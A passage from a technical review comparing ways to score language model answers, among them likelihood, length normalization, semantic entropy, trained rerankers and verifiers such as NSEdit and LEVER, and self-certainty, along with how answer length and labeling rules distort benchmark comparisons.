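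This score beat the plain likelihood of the top answer in seven of the ten settings on TriviaQA and the science questions, and tied with it in the other three. The gain was about 0.12 for Llama 2 13B on both datasets, and at most 0.03 for the other models.

None of these methods trains a new model, but all except length normalization and TokenSAR use examples labeled for quality to choose attention heads, a rank $k$ or a threshold. Part of their advantage over plain likelihood may therefore come from these labels, as it does for a trained scorer.

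### How answer length and faulty labels distort the comparison

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of methods on question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the most uncertain ones are discarded. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding in a perfect order. The table gives the ratio by answer length in characters, for two base models combined.

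| Method | 1–2 | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| TokenSAR | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Similarity between samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

For answers of one or two characters, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, no method beat plain likelihood. On long answers, likelihood lost most of its value, and neither normalization nor TokenSAR prevented this. Claim-conditioned probability lost less. It replaces tokens with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the meaning changes, so uncertainty about wording counts for less. It was also better than likelihood at finding false claims in generated biographies, with an AUROC of 0.74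 against 0.65 for a Mistral model. Similarity between sampled answers, measured with a separate model that judges whether one text implies another, did best on long answers.

The columns differ in task as well as length. The shortest answers come mostly from multiple-choice tests, and the longer ones from translation, summarization and mathematics, so some of the decline may reflect the tasks. Plain likelihood sometimes ranks short answers better than sampling does. On TriviaQA, Lin and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 for plain likelihood and 0.82 to 0.84 for similarity between samples.

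The labels can also distort such comparisons. Many studies count an answer as right if its word overlap with a short reference exceeds a threshold. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches, and the answer contains the whole reference. ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap measure, is then 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29. Nguyen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, which would make this answer wrong. The answer's length also lowers its likelihood, so the comparison credits likelihood with detecting an error that isn't there.

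Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show that this happens in practice in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They evaluated eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of labeling answers. The ranking of the methods changed with the labels, and the results for likelihood, normalized likelihood and probes shifted the most. Answer length alone was a competitive measure of uncertainty under word-overlap labels, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. Of the labeling methods, language-model judges agreed best with human grades on a set of 450 answers. G-NLL's AUROC dropped when Aichberger and colleagues switched from word overlap to a language-model judge, which fits this account.

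Other labeling rules favor long answers. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference phrase. With the faulty template, which produced answers of about 45 words, 81% of Llama's retrieval-based answers on the technical documents counted as right under that rule, but only 5% did under a word-overlap rule. Across all the models in their study, switching from containment to word overlap lowered the AUROC of likelihood from 0.65–0.81 to 0.55–0.72.

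Language-model judges reduce the length problem, but they can share other errors with the methods under test. The table above uses AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, and the method that did best on long answers uses a similar kind of model. Vashurin and colleagues also measured translation quality with COMET, a metric made for that task. Methods based on textual implication clearly won under AlignScore, but no method clearly won under COMET, and the basic scores computed from token probabilities did best for Mistral.

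## A code-repair experiment that used both scores

In 2022, Hu and colleagues repaired faulty Java functions using both sequence likelihood and scores from rerankers, which are separate networks trained to pick out correct fixes. They concluded that the rerankers learn "an extrinsic signal that differs from the main model's intrinsic confidence". Intrinsic confidence here means sequence likelihood. This is an early and explicit claim that a trained score holds information that likelihood lacks.

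The functions come from *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild* (2018), which collected GitHub code from before and after bug fixes and divided the functions into two sets by length. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of programming benchmarks, includes both sets. The set of functions with up to 50 tokens has 46,680 examples for training, 5,835 for validation and 5,835 for testing. In the main version, placeholders replace the names of variables, methods and types. A fix counts as correct only if it matches the developer's version exactly.

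NSEdit, the system built by Hu and colleagues, writes only the changes to a function, as a short list of "delete" and "insert" commands with positions. Most repair models of the time rewrote the whole function. The median correct edit is eight tokens long, so likelihood should work well here, because it ranks short answers more accurately than long ones.

### How NSEdit combines the scores

Beam search produces five candidate edits for each function, and two rerankers score them. One reranker has the same encoder–decoder architecture as the generator (the "Transformer reranker"), and the other has only an encoder. Both use the listwise loss described earlier. Each reranker's contribution, $r_k$, is the logarithm of the softmax score that it gives candidate $k$ after dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 0.5. This doubles every difference between raw scores, so a lead of one point becomes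 a ratio of 7.4 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. The final score adds both rerankers to the log-likelihood:

$$S_k = \log p(y_k \mid x) + 0.4\, r_k^{\text{Transformer}} + 0.4\, r_k^{\text{encoder}}.$$

Hu and colleagues searched for the two weights that gave the highest accuracy on the validation set. Suppose two candidates have likelihoods of 0.30 and 0.20, and both rerankers give the first a probability of 0.10 and the second 0.60. Their final scores are −3.05 and −2.02, so the second candidate wins. A candidate with half the likelihood of another still scores higher if both rerankers give it more than 2.4 times the other's probability.

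The same sum also serves as a confidence score for comparing different functions, although listwise scores don't reflect how good the candidates are overall. If both rerankers give all five candidates equal raw scores, each candidate's total falls by 1.29, equivalent to dividing its likelihood by 3.6, whether the candidates are all good or all bad. If both rerankers clearly favor the same candidate, its total hardly falls. The rerankers can therefore contribute to comparisons across functions only by showing how far a candidate stands out from the other four.

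### Correct fixes at 50% precision

When NSEdit proposes its top-ranked fix for every function, 24.04% of the fixes are correct. To raise this precision, Hu and colleagues discarded fixes that scored below a threshold. At 50% precision, recall was 38.4% with the combined score and 22.4% with the beam search likelihood. The combined score had higher recall at every level of precision.

Recall here must again mean the share of correct top-ranked fixes that pass the threshold, because the paper reports 100% recall when the system always answers. The table converts the results to counts per 1,000 buggy functions, assuming that both scores filter the same proposed fixes.

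| Rule | Fixes proposed | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1,000 | 240 | 760 |
| Combined score, 50% precision | 185 | 92 | 92 |
| Likelihood, 50% precision | 108 | 54 | 54 |

The paper doesn't state whether the likelihood threshold applies to the reranked fixes or to beam search's own first choices. If it applies to beam search's choices, likelihood would keep about 50 correct fixes out of 100 proposed, and the comparison would also mix two abilities: choosing a fix from a list and identifying which chosen fixes to trust. Better choices are still unlikely to explain the whole difference, because reranking adds a net 17 correct first choices per 1,000 functions, while the combined score keeps about 40 more correct fixes than likelihood does.

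### What the rerankers add to the choice of fix

Hu and colleagues also measured how often each version of the system ranked a correct fix first. Beam search found a correct fix for only 36.35% of the functions, so no reordering could rank a correct fix first more often than that. The last column shows how often a correct fix came first when the list contained one.

| Ranking by | Top-1 accuracy | When a correct fix is listed |
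|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 22.35% | 61.5% |
| Transformer reranker alone | 18.47% | 50.8% |
| Transformer reranker alone, fine-tuned on validation data | 21.17% | 58.2% |
| Likelihood and both rerankers | 22.76% | 62.6% |
| Likelihood and both rerankers, fine-tuned on validation data | 24.04% | 66.1% |

The Transformer reranker alone picked a correct fix less often than likelihood did, even after fine-tuning. Only the combination of the two scores did better. Without the validation data, the combination led likelihood by 0.41 percentage points, or about 24 of the 5,835 test functions, and was slightly worse at placing a correct fix in the top two, three or four. The paper's appendix contradicts the top-1 figures by describing the combination without fine-tuning as no better than beam search and the fine-tuned Transformer reranker as better.

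The full gain of 1.69 points mattered on this benchmark, where the previous best accuracy was 22.64%. A year later, *RAP-Gen* (2023) listed the system as the best on these data. But on functions of 51 to 100 tokens, reranking raised accuracy by only 0.15 points, from 13.72% to 13.87%, or about 10 of 6,545 functions.

### Other explanations for the advantage

The combined score contains the likelihood, so its success doesn't show that a trained score is better than likelihood. Hu and colleagues report no threshold results for the rerankers alone, and the one reranker they tested alone was worse at choosing fixes. The combination also uses three networks instead of one, and averaging several networks often improves a ranking, as Rabanser and Papernot found for image classifiers. A fair control would therefore add the log-likelihoods of two more generators, trained without labels for right and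 wrong candidates.

The rerankers also learned from data that the generator never used for training. They were fine-tuned with one pass over the validation set, which is an eighth the size of the training set, and about three quarters of the gain in top-1 accuracy came with this step. These examples probably helped more than the same number of training examples would have, because the rerankers' original training lists came from programs the generator had already trained on, where its mistakes may be unusual. The validation lists showed its mistakes on new programs. By contrast, *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022) trains a translation reranker using only the generator's own training set. Hu and colleagues could have separated the effect of the extra data by fine-tuning the generator on the validation set too, but they don't report doing so.

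Another difficulty is that the rerankers were trained only on lists that contained a correct fix. About 63.6% of the test functions had no correct fix among their five candidates, and these functions account for 84% of the wrong fixes that NSEdit proposes when it always answers. Most of the errors that a threshold has to filter out therefore come from a kind of list that was not in the rerankers' training data.

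The rerankers might still help with such lists if no candidate stands out, but the likelihoods of the five candidates also show whether one does. A fix with a likelihood of 0.20 looks safer if the next candidate has 0.01 than if it has 0.19. The likelihood threshold doesn't account for this difference because it uses only one candidate's likelihood. The ratio that Flores and colleagues use, described earlier, measures it without a reranker. Some of the rise in recall from 22.4% to 38.4% may therefore reflect information already in the beam search results.

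The individual token probabilities may provide more information. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, compared confidence scores for 14 models on 777 JavaScript and TypeScript bugs. The lowest token probability had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.45 with exact-match correctness, compared with 0.13 to 0.39 for length-normalized likelihood. On changes requested by human code reviewers, which usually allow more than one solution, normalized likelihood did better. The lowest token probability may have a smaller advantage on bugs for NSEdit. The 14 models rewrote whole snippets, so many near-certain copied tokens diluted the average, whereas NSEdit's edits contain few such tokens.

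### What exact matching counts as wrong

Some of the "bugs" in the data have no effect on what the program does. Hu and colleagues show examples such as a missing annotation, an unnecessary logging line and the misspelling "occured" in an error message. A model is correct only if it predicts which change the developer happened to make.

Exact matching also rejects fixes that work. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) asked models to fill in missing lines in Python projects that had test suites. About half of the GPT-3.5 completions that passed every test didn't match the original line. The Codex model's fixes passed the tests for 23.33% of 120 one-line Java bugs and matched the developer's fix for 19.17%.

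The difference can be much larger for security flaws. The models tested by Lin, Liu and colleagues matched the developer's fix in 3.7% to 12.0% of cases, but 40.2% to 72.9% of their fixes removed the security warning without causing another. This second standard is lenient because a fix can remove a warning and still break the program. *Decided or Open?* (2026) notes that exact matching rejects fixes that differ from the developer's only in local names or annotations. The placeholders in the main dataset should prevent many of the naming mismatches, but not those caused by annotations.

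If a tenth of the 92 fixes counted as wrong at the combined score's threshold actually work, the score's real precision there is 55% rather than 50%. It isn't clear which score exact matching favors, because the generator and the rerankers both learned from the developers' exact wording. The rerankers may therefore help partly by predicting how developers write a fix, and the experiment can't separate this from recognizing working code.

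### A held-out test for added information

A direct test would first predict correctness from likelihood and length, then add the reranker score and check whether the predictions improve on new examples. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a formal version of this test to study what the internal states of language models contain. Let $Y$ be the correctness of a fix, $B$ the baseline features and $R$ the new score. One trains a predictor on $B$ and another of the same type on $B$ and $R$ together, and measures the average log loss $L$ of each on held-out data:

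$$\text{added information} = L(Y \mid B) - L(Y \mid B, R).$$

Testing the two scores separately can't replace this. Suppose 50 of 100 fixes are wrong. Likelihood flags 40 of the wrong fixes, a second score flags only the other 10, and neither flags a correct fix. Likelihood then classifies 90% of the fixes correctly and the second score only 60%, but together they classify all of them correctly. So the Transformer reranker may still add information despite its low accuracy on its own. A score can also do well alone but only repeat what the baseline already provides.

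For NSEdit, the baseline should include the likelihood and length of the proposed fix, its lowest token probability and the likelihoods of the other four candidates. A test with one proposed fix per function would show whether the rerankers help decide which fixes to trust. A separate test on pairs of right and wrong candidates for the same function would show whether they help choose between fixes. The predictor must also be flexible enough to use the baseline well. Otherwise, the reranker could get credit for a pattern in likelihood and length that a simple formula missed.

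In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran a similar test using a model's hidden states instead of a reranker. Their baseline combined token probabilities, answer length, agreement between samples, and the text of the question and answer. They tested a Qwen and a Llama model on two cybersecurity tasks: recalling the identifiers of known attacks and software weaknesses, and answering multiple-choice questions.

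| Task and model | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

When used alone, the hidden states did better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but they improved on the baseline much less on identifiers because it was already nearly perfect. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the gain by the gap between the baseline and a ceiling. With a perfect AUROC of 1 as a rough ceiling, the hidden states closed about 14% of the gap on identifiers for both models. On multiple choice, they closed about 16% for one model and 24% for the other.

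A new signal looks more valuable when the baseline is weak. When Li and colleagues added Llama's full written response to the multiple-choice baseline, the gain from the new signal fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and other generation signals from the baseline increased the gain but made the final predictions worse.

The baseline should also include a measure of the question's difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that adding hidden states to a baseline of answer length and token confidence raised AUROC by 0.095 on 599 logic questions. When the baseline also included question length and the depth of the required proof, the gain was only 0.032, and its confidence interval included zero. In code repair, the length of the faulty function would be a simple measure of difficulty.

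### How far NSEdit goes towards this test

NSEdit's experiment is a partial test, because it compares likelihood alone with likelihood plus the rerankers on held-out functions. The gain in top-1 accuracy, about 99 functions, is unlikely to be due to chance in the test sample. Reordering could affect the result only for the 2,121 functions with a correct fix on the list, and even if the result had changed for all of them, the gain would be more than two standard errors. The difference at 50% precision is even larger, about 539 correct fixes against 314 on the full test set. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

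The evidence supports a narrower claim than the quoted sentence. With their extra data, the rerankers added useful information to the likelihood of a single candidate. The experiment doesn't show that they add any to a baseline that also includes length, the lowest token probability and the other candidates' likelihoods. Testing this would require fitting a small predictor to part of the saved generator and reranker outputs for the test functions, but no retraining of the generator or rerankers.

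It is also unclear whether the advantage would carry over to unfamiliar software, because the training, validation and test functions come from overlapping Java packages. Hu and colleagues built another dataset to study this problem. When training and validation functions came from the same packages but test functions came from different ones, a simpler version of NSEdit repaired 26.14% of the validation functions but only 9.07% of the test functions. These tests didn't use rerankers, so they don't show whether the trained scores would still help.

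## Choosing among the same candidate answers

When two scores choose from the same list of candidates, any difference in accuracy comes from the scores. Three baselines help interpret the results. Random choice gives the accuracy of a typical sample, and majority vote (also called self-consistency) returns the most common final answer. The best possible selector succeeds whenever the list contains a right answer, so its accuracy is a ceiling for every other method. Few experiments compare likelihood directly with a trained scorer, and most compare one of them with majority vote.

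### Likelihood against an inverse model

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) compared the two measures directly on 32 solutions per problem from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The problems came from GSM8K and from Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers arithmetically to reach a target.

The trained scorer is an "inverse model". It reads a problem $P$ and a proposed answer $A$, and estimates how likely the generator's written reasoning $C$ is, given both. A candidate's score is the average log-probability per token,

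$$s = \frac{1}{|C|+1}\,\log q(C \mid P, A),$$

where the extra 1 counts the end marker. The score is thus itself a length-normalized likelihood, but under a different model that sees the answer first.

The inverse model began as a copy of the generator. Training it only to reproduce the reasoning behind right answers worked poorly, because the model tended to ignore the answer, which is far shorter than the reasoning. Korman therefore added a loss that uses correctness labels. For each training problem with both right and wrong solutions, this loss is $\max(0,\ 1-(\ell_+-\ell_-))$, where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the right and wrong solutions. The loss is zero when $\ell_+$ exceeds $\ell_-$ by at least 1.

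The test used only the 3,483 Countdown problems and 472 GSM8K problems whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers, so the best possible accuracy is 100%.

| Selected by | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Generator's log-probability | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Random choice | 56.1% | 63.8% |

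On GSM8K, choosing by the generator's log-probability did no better than chance, consistent with the near-zero correlations within questions that Zenn and Geiping found. On Countdown, it closed 45% of the gap between random and perfect choice, while the inverse model closed 93%. Picking the answer with the shortest reasoning also beat log-probability on both tasks. Wrong Countdown solutions tend to be long because the model tries one idea after another, so log-probability may partly reflect length there. Korman doesn't specify whether the baseline sums or averages the token log-probabilities.

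All selectors tie on the problems left out of the test, so over the full test sets the inverse model's lead over log-probability would shrink from 21 percentage points to about 15 on Countdown (5,000 problems) and from 13 to about 5 on GSM8K (1,319 problems).

The inverse model's lead over majority vote on GSM8K is within the noise, but the two methods succeed on different problems. On the 141 problems where right answers were a minority of the samples, the inverse model chose correctly 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%. On the other 331 problems, the vote was right 99.7% of the time and the inverse model 92.7%. Compared with the vote, the inverse model therefore gained about 27 problems and lost about 23. On Countdown, it was right on 92.9% of the problems where right answers were in the minority, against 38.8% for the vote, and lost nothing on the rest.

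Countdown may overstate how well the trained scorer works on other tasks. A Countdown answer is a complete expression, so checking it takes only a little arithmetic, which a short program could do without error. A GSM8K answer is a single number that reveals almost nothing about how the model reached it. The GSM8K result is therefore probably the better guide to tasks without an easy check. On GSM8K, the trained score clearly beat likelihood but not a simple vote count.

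The inverse model also needed fewer samples. Korman accepted the first candidate whose score from the inverse model passed a threshold. With about four draws per problem, this rule reached 96.2% on Countdown, while majority vote with early stopping reached 66.7%. On GSM8K, the advantage over the vote was significant only when few samples were allowed.

### Verifiers that read the whole list

Majority vote uses the other candidates' answers, which a score based on one candidate alone can't take into account. Kim and colleagues built a verifier that uses information from each candidate and from the others. It passes the generator's final hidden states for every candidate's answer through a single transformer layer. One part of the layer lets each answer use information from all the others, another part only from candidates with an equivalent answer, and a third only from itself. The verifier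 also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer.

For training, the researchers sampled 64 solutions to each of 224 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and labeled them by comparing their answers symbolically with the known answers. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answer, in percent, with 64 candidates per problem. The single-answer verifier has the same architecture but processes one candidate at a time, and the reward model is a separate 7-billion-parameter model.

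| Selected by | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | AMC12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Majority vote | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 |
| Single-answer verifier | 72.5 | 46.3 | 51.6 | 46.2 | 31.8 |
| Single-answer verifier with votes | 74.4 | 52.1 | 53.1 | 47.1 | 31.8 |
| Reward model | 73.9 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 33.9 |
| Whole-list verifier | 76.1 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 51.0 | 35.4 |

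The trained scorers beat majority vote by the most on the harder sets, where the most common answer is often wrong. Giving the verifier the whole list of candidates helped on every set. Part of that benefit comes from counting how many candidates agree, so the fairest comparison is with the single-answer verifier when its scores are used to weight votes. The whole-list verifier scored 1.6 to 5.6 points higher. The largest difference is on AMC12 and amounts to only seven or eight of its 134 problems. With four candidates, the whole-list verifier had no advantage over the best alternatives, and its gains became consistent only from 16 candidates on. The comparison doesn't include the best possible accuracy.

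The researchers also didn't use likelihood to select answers, but they measured the AUROC of length-normalized likelihood, computed on the final answer's tokens, over all candidates to all problems. On Omni-MATH it was 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the single-answer verifier and 0.93 for the whole-list verifier. Because this AUROC compares candidates from different problems as well as candidates for the same problem, we can't tell from these figures how well likelihood would have worked for selecting answers.

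Voting depends on recognizing when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for free text. When Kim and colleagues replaced the symbolic comparison of answers with coin flips, the accuracy of voting weighted by a small classifier's scores fell from 32.1% to 24.6% on Omni-MATH, about the level of choosing at random. The whole-list verifier's accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 33.6% when it was trained with the same faulty comparisons.

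A language model can also read the candidates as text and pick the best one. *GenSelect* (2025) proposes this method, which relies on the existing abilities of reasoning models. When Kim and colleagues used their 1.5-billion-parameter generator as the judge, it chose correctly from 16 candidates on 35.6% of AIME problems, compared with 35.7% for majority vote and 46.2% for the whole-list verifier. The judge took about 130 seconds per list, while the verifier took 0.006 seconds. A judge this small is a weak test of the method, but the result suggests that seeing all the candidates doesn't help much without training or a capable model.

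Training also improves verifiers that write out their reasoning. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared two verifiers built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. One had two examples in its prompt, and the other had been fine-tuned on verification reasoning written by GPT-4o. The fine-tuned verifier matched the prompted one with up to 16 times less computation and did better overall.

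A strong verifier may select well simply because it can solve the problem itself and pick the candidate that matches its own solution. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this with five verifiers and a fixed pool of candidate answers to questions about videos. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates, but weak verifiers also responded to an answer's position in the list instead of to the video. Some gains from selection were real, including one of 7.9 points over majority vote on the TempCompass benchmark, from a verifier built on a different model. But a lead over majority vote doesn't by itself show that a scorer judges candidates well. A second solver would also add information that the generator's likelihood lacks, though it would require running another capable model.

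### Trained scorers that only match the vote

A trained scorer may have learned the wrong thing for the task. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) tests questions about cause and effect that have several correct answers. One type asks which variables a study should adjust for to isolate the effect of one variable on another, and many different sets may qualify. The correct answers then split the vote, much as different wordings of an answer split a model's probability. If a wrong answer is more probable than any single correct one, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

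Each selector chose from the same eight candidates. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences chose a correct answer 30.5% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the generator's own yes-or-no confidence, 30.8% for majority vote and 27.3% for a language-model judge. Increasing the judge to 72 billion parameters matched majority vote. A program that checks each candidate against the rules of causal inference reached 42.1%. It applies the same rule as the grading, so it serves more as a reference point than as a competing method. Its score shows that the lists contained many correct answers that the reward model did not choose.

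Training another reward model on better labels, the program's own scores, didn't solve the problem either. On questions about the size of a causal effect, this model chose no better than majority vote and didn't improve with longer lists of candidates, whereas the program kept improving.

### Self-certainty and Deep Think with Confidence

Other researchers have tried to improve selection without training a scorer. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, replace the probability of the chosen token with a measure of the whole distribution at each step. For an answer of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

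$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\bigr).$$

This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's distribution. It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the distribution becomes more concentrated.

Self-certainty depends strongly on how close to zero each unchosen token's probability is, while sequence likelihood uses only the probabilities of the chosen tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, the distributions (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001) give the most probable token the same probability, but their self-certainties are 2.1 and 3.0.

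Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of recent mathematics problems, selection by average log-probability stopped improving or got worse beyond 16 samples, while selection by self-certainty kept improving up to 64. Average log-probability tended to favor longer responses and those that never reached an answer, for instance because the model started repeating itself. Self-certainty gave such responses low scores.

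On questions with a definite answer, however, self-certainty was less accurate than majority vote. With 64 samples on MATH, the first usable answer was right 49.1% of the time, the one with the highest self-certainty 56.7%, and the most common one 63.4%. Kang and colleagues then combined the two signals by ranking the $N$ samples by self-certainty and giving the sample at rank $r$ a vote of $(N-r+1)^p$. Setting $p=0$ gives an ordinary vote, and a very large $p$ selects the top-ranked sample. The best setting for 64 samples, $p=1.2$, reached 64.1%. On GSM8K, the best setting beat the vote by only 0.08 points. Self-certainty therefore adds a little to the vote, although the researchers chose $p$ by comparing results on these same benchmarks. It is most clearly useful for tasks such as writing code, where no two samples match and a vote is impossible.

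In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure, the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. An average over a long solution can hide one confused passage, so they also average the measure over a sliding window of up to 2,048 tokens, over the least confident tenth of these windows, and over the last 2,048 tokens. They then discard the less confident solutions to each problem and take a weighted vote among the rest.

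The table compares a single sample, a vote among 512 solutions, and a weighted vote among the 10% of those solutions with the most confident endings. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

| Model and test | Single sample | Majority vote | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
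| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

This method beat the vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test, sometimes by a few tenths of a point, and lost in the other three. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence on problems that the model gets wrong. Keeping the most confident 90% of solutions was safer but rarely changed accuracy much. Weighting the votes by average confidence without discarding any solutions changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the gains came from discarding the less confident solutions.

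Each competition has only about 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is roughly one problem, and the largest gain in the table is about four. The researchers repeated each test 64 times, but always with the same problems and the same pool of solutions, so the sample of problems is no larger. The method also saves computation by stopping a solution once its confidence drops. On AIME 2025, this cut the tokens generated by GPT-OSS-120B by 85% without lowering accuracy.

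Neither study included a trained scorer. Both suggest that token probabilities contain more information about which candidate is right than sequence likelihood does, so a trained scorer may beat likelihood but not a better summary of the same probabilities.

### From translation rerankers to LEVER

In *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Lee, Auli and Ranzato trained a model to predict which translations in a beam-search list would have the highest BLEU scores. Reranking with this model improved translations by up to 4 BLEU points over beam search. It also complemented rerankers based on the likelihoods of other generative models, an early sign that the two kinds of score carry different information.

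Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested likelihood alone as a way to choose among code samples in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. Choosing from 100 samples by average token log-probability raised this to 44.5%, while choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have raised it to 77.5%. Choosing by summed log-probability could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

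In 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a verifier on sampled solutions, each labeled correct or incorrect according to its final answer, and used it to choose among 100 new solutions to each test problem. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

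LEVER, a system by Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), combines the two scores explicitly. A code model samples programs, the system runs them, and a trained verifier reads the question, the program and the result of running it. The verifier's output is the probability $v(y)$ that program $y$ is correct. LEVER multiplies it by the program's probability under the code model, and adds up the products for all programs that give the same result $r$:

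$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{result}(y)=r} p(y \mid x)\, v(y).$$

An invented example shows the purpose of each factor. Program A has a generation probability of 0.30 and a verification probability of 0.20, B has 0.10 and 0.90, and C has 0.001 and 0.95. Using only the generation probability, the system picks A, despite its low verification probability. If it uses only the verification probability, it picks C, which scores slightly higher than B but which the code model would almost never generate. The products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.00095, so the combination picks B. LEVER raised accuracy by 4.6 to 10.9 percentage points over the code model without a verifier on four sets of questions about databases, tables, mathematics and basic programming.

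Weighted voting estimates the same formula from samples. A model sampled without adjustments produces each answer in proportion to its probability, so adding up the verifier's scores over all samples with the same final answer estimates LEVER's sum, up to a constant multiple. Kim and colleagues sampled this way, so their results give an idea of what each factor in the formula contributes.

Removing the single-answer verifier, which leaves an ordinary majority vote, lowered accuracy on all five test sets, by 1.2 points on MATH and 11.2 on AIME. Removing the votes lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 5.8 points on four sets and made no difference on Omni-MATH. The votes mattered much more when a small Llama model generated the answers. In that case, the verifier chose correctly for 16.7% of MATH problems on its own and 29.5% with votes. This is good evidence that the verifier and the votes complement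 each other. Combining them also avoids one weakness of NSEdit's ensemble, because the vote requires no additional network.

But the benefit depends on the scale of the scores. Adding votes to the 7-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy on all five sets, with a drop from 46.9% to 38.8% on AIME. As with the weighted votes described earlier, if the scores are too close together, many copies of a wrong answer can outweigh the correct one even when the scorer ranks every pair correctly. A failed combination is therefore weak evidence that two scores contain the same information, because a different scale might have made it work.

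### More candidates, more convincing mistakes

A longer list is more likely to contain a right answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly. This is the main objection to using trained scorers for selection. In a 2021 study by Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier's accuracy rose until the list reached about 400 solutions and then declined, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

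The simplest case is a verifier that only accepts or rejects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes one that accepts a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Let the generator be right with probability $p$, so that a candidate passes with probability $s = p\tau + (1-p)f$. If the $N$ candidates are independent and the system returns a random accepted one, it is right with probability

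$$\frac{p\,\tau}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one candidate passes, but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose each sample is right with probability $p = 0.1$, and right and wrong answers pass with probabilities $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. Accuracy is then 9% with one sample and 43% with ten, and it never exceeds 50%, although a list of 100 almost certainly contains a right answer. For a harder question with $p = 0.01$, the limit is 8%.

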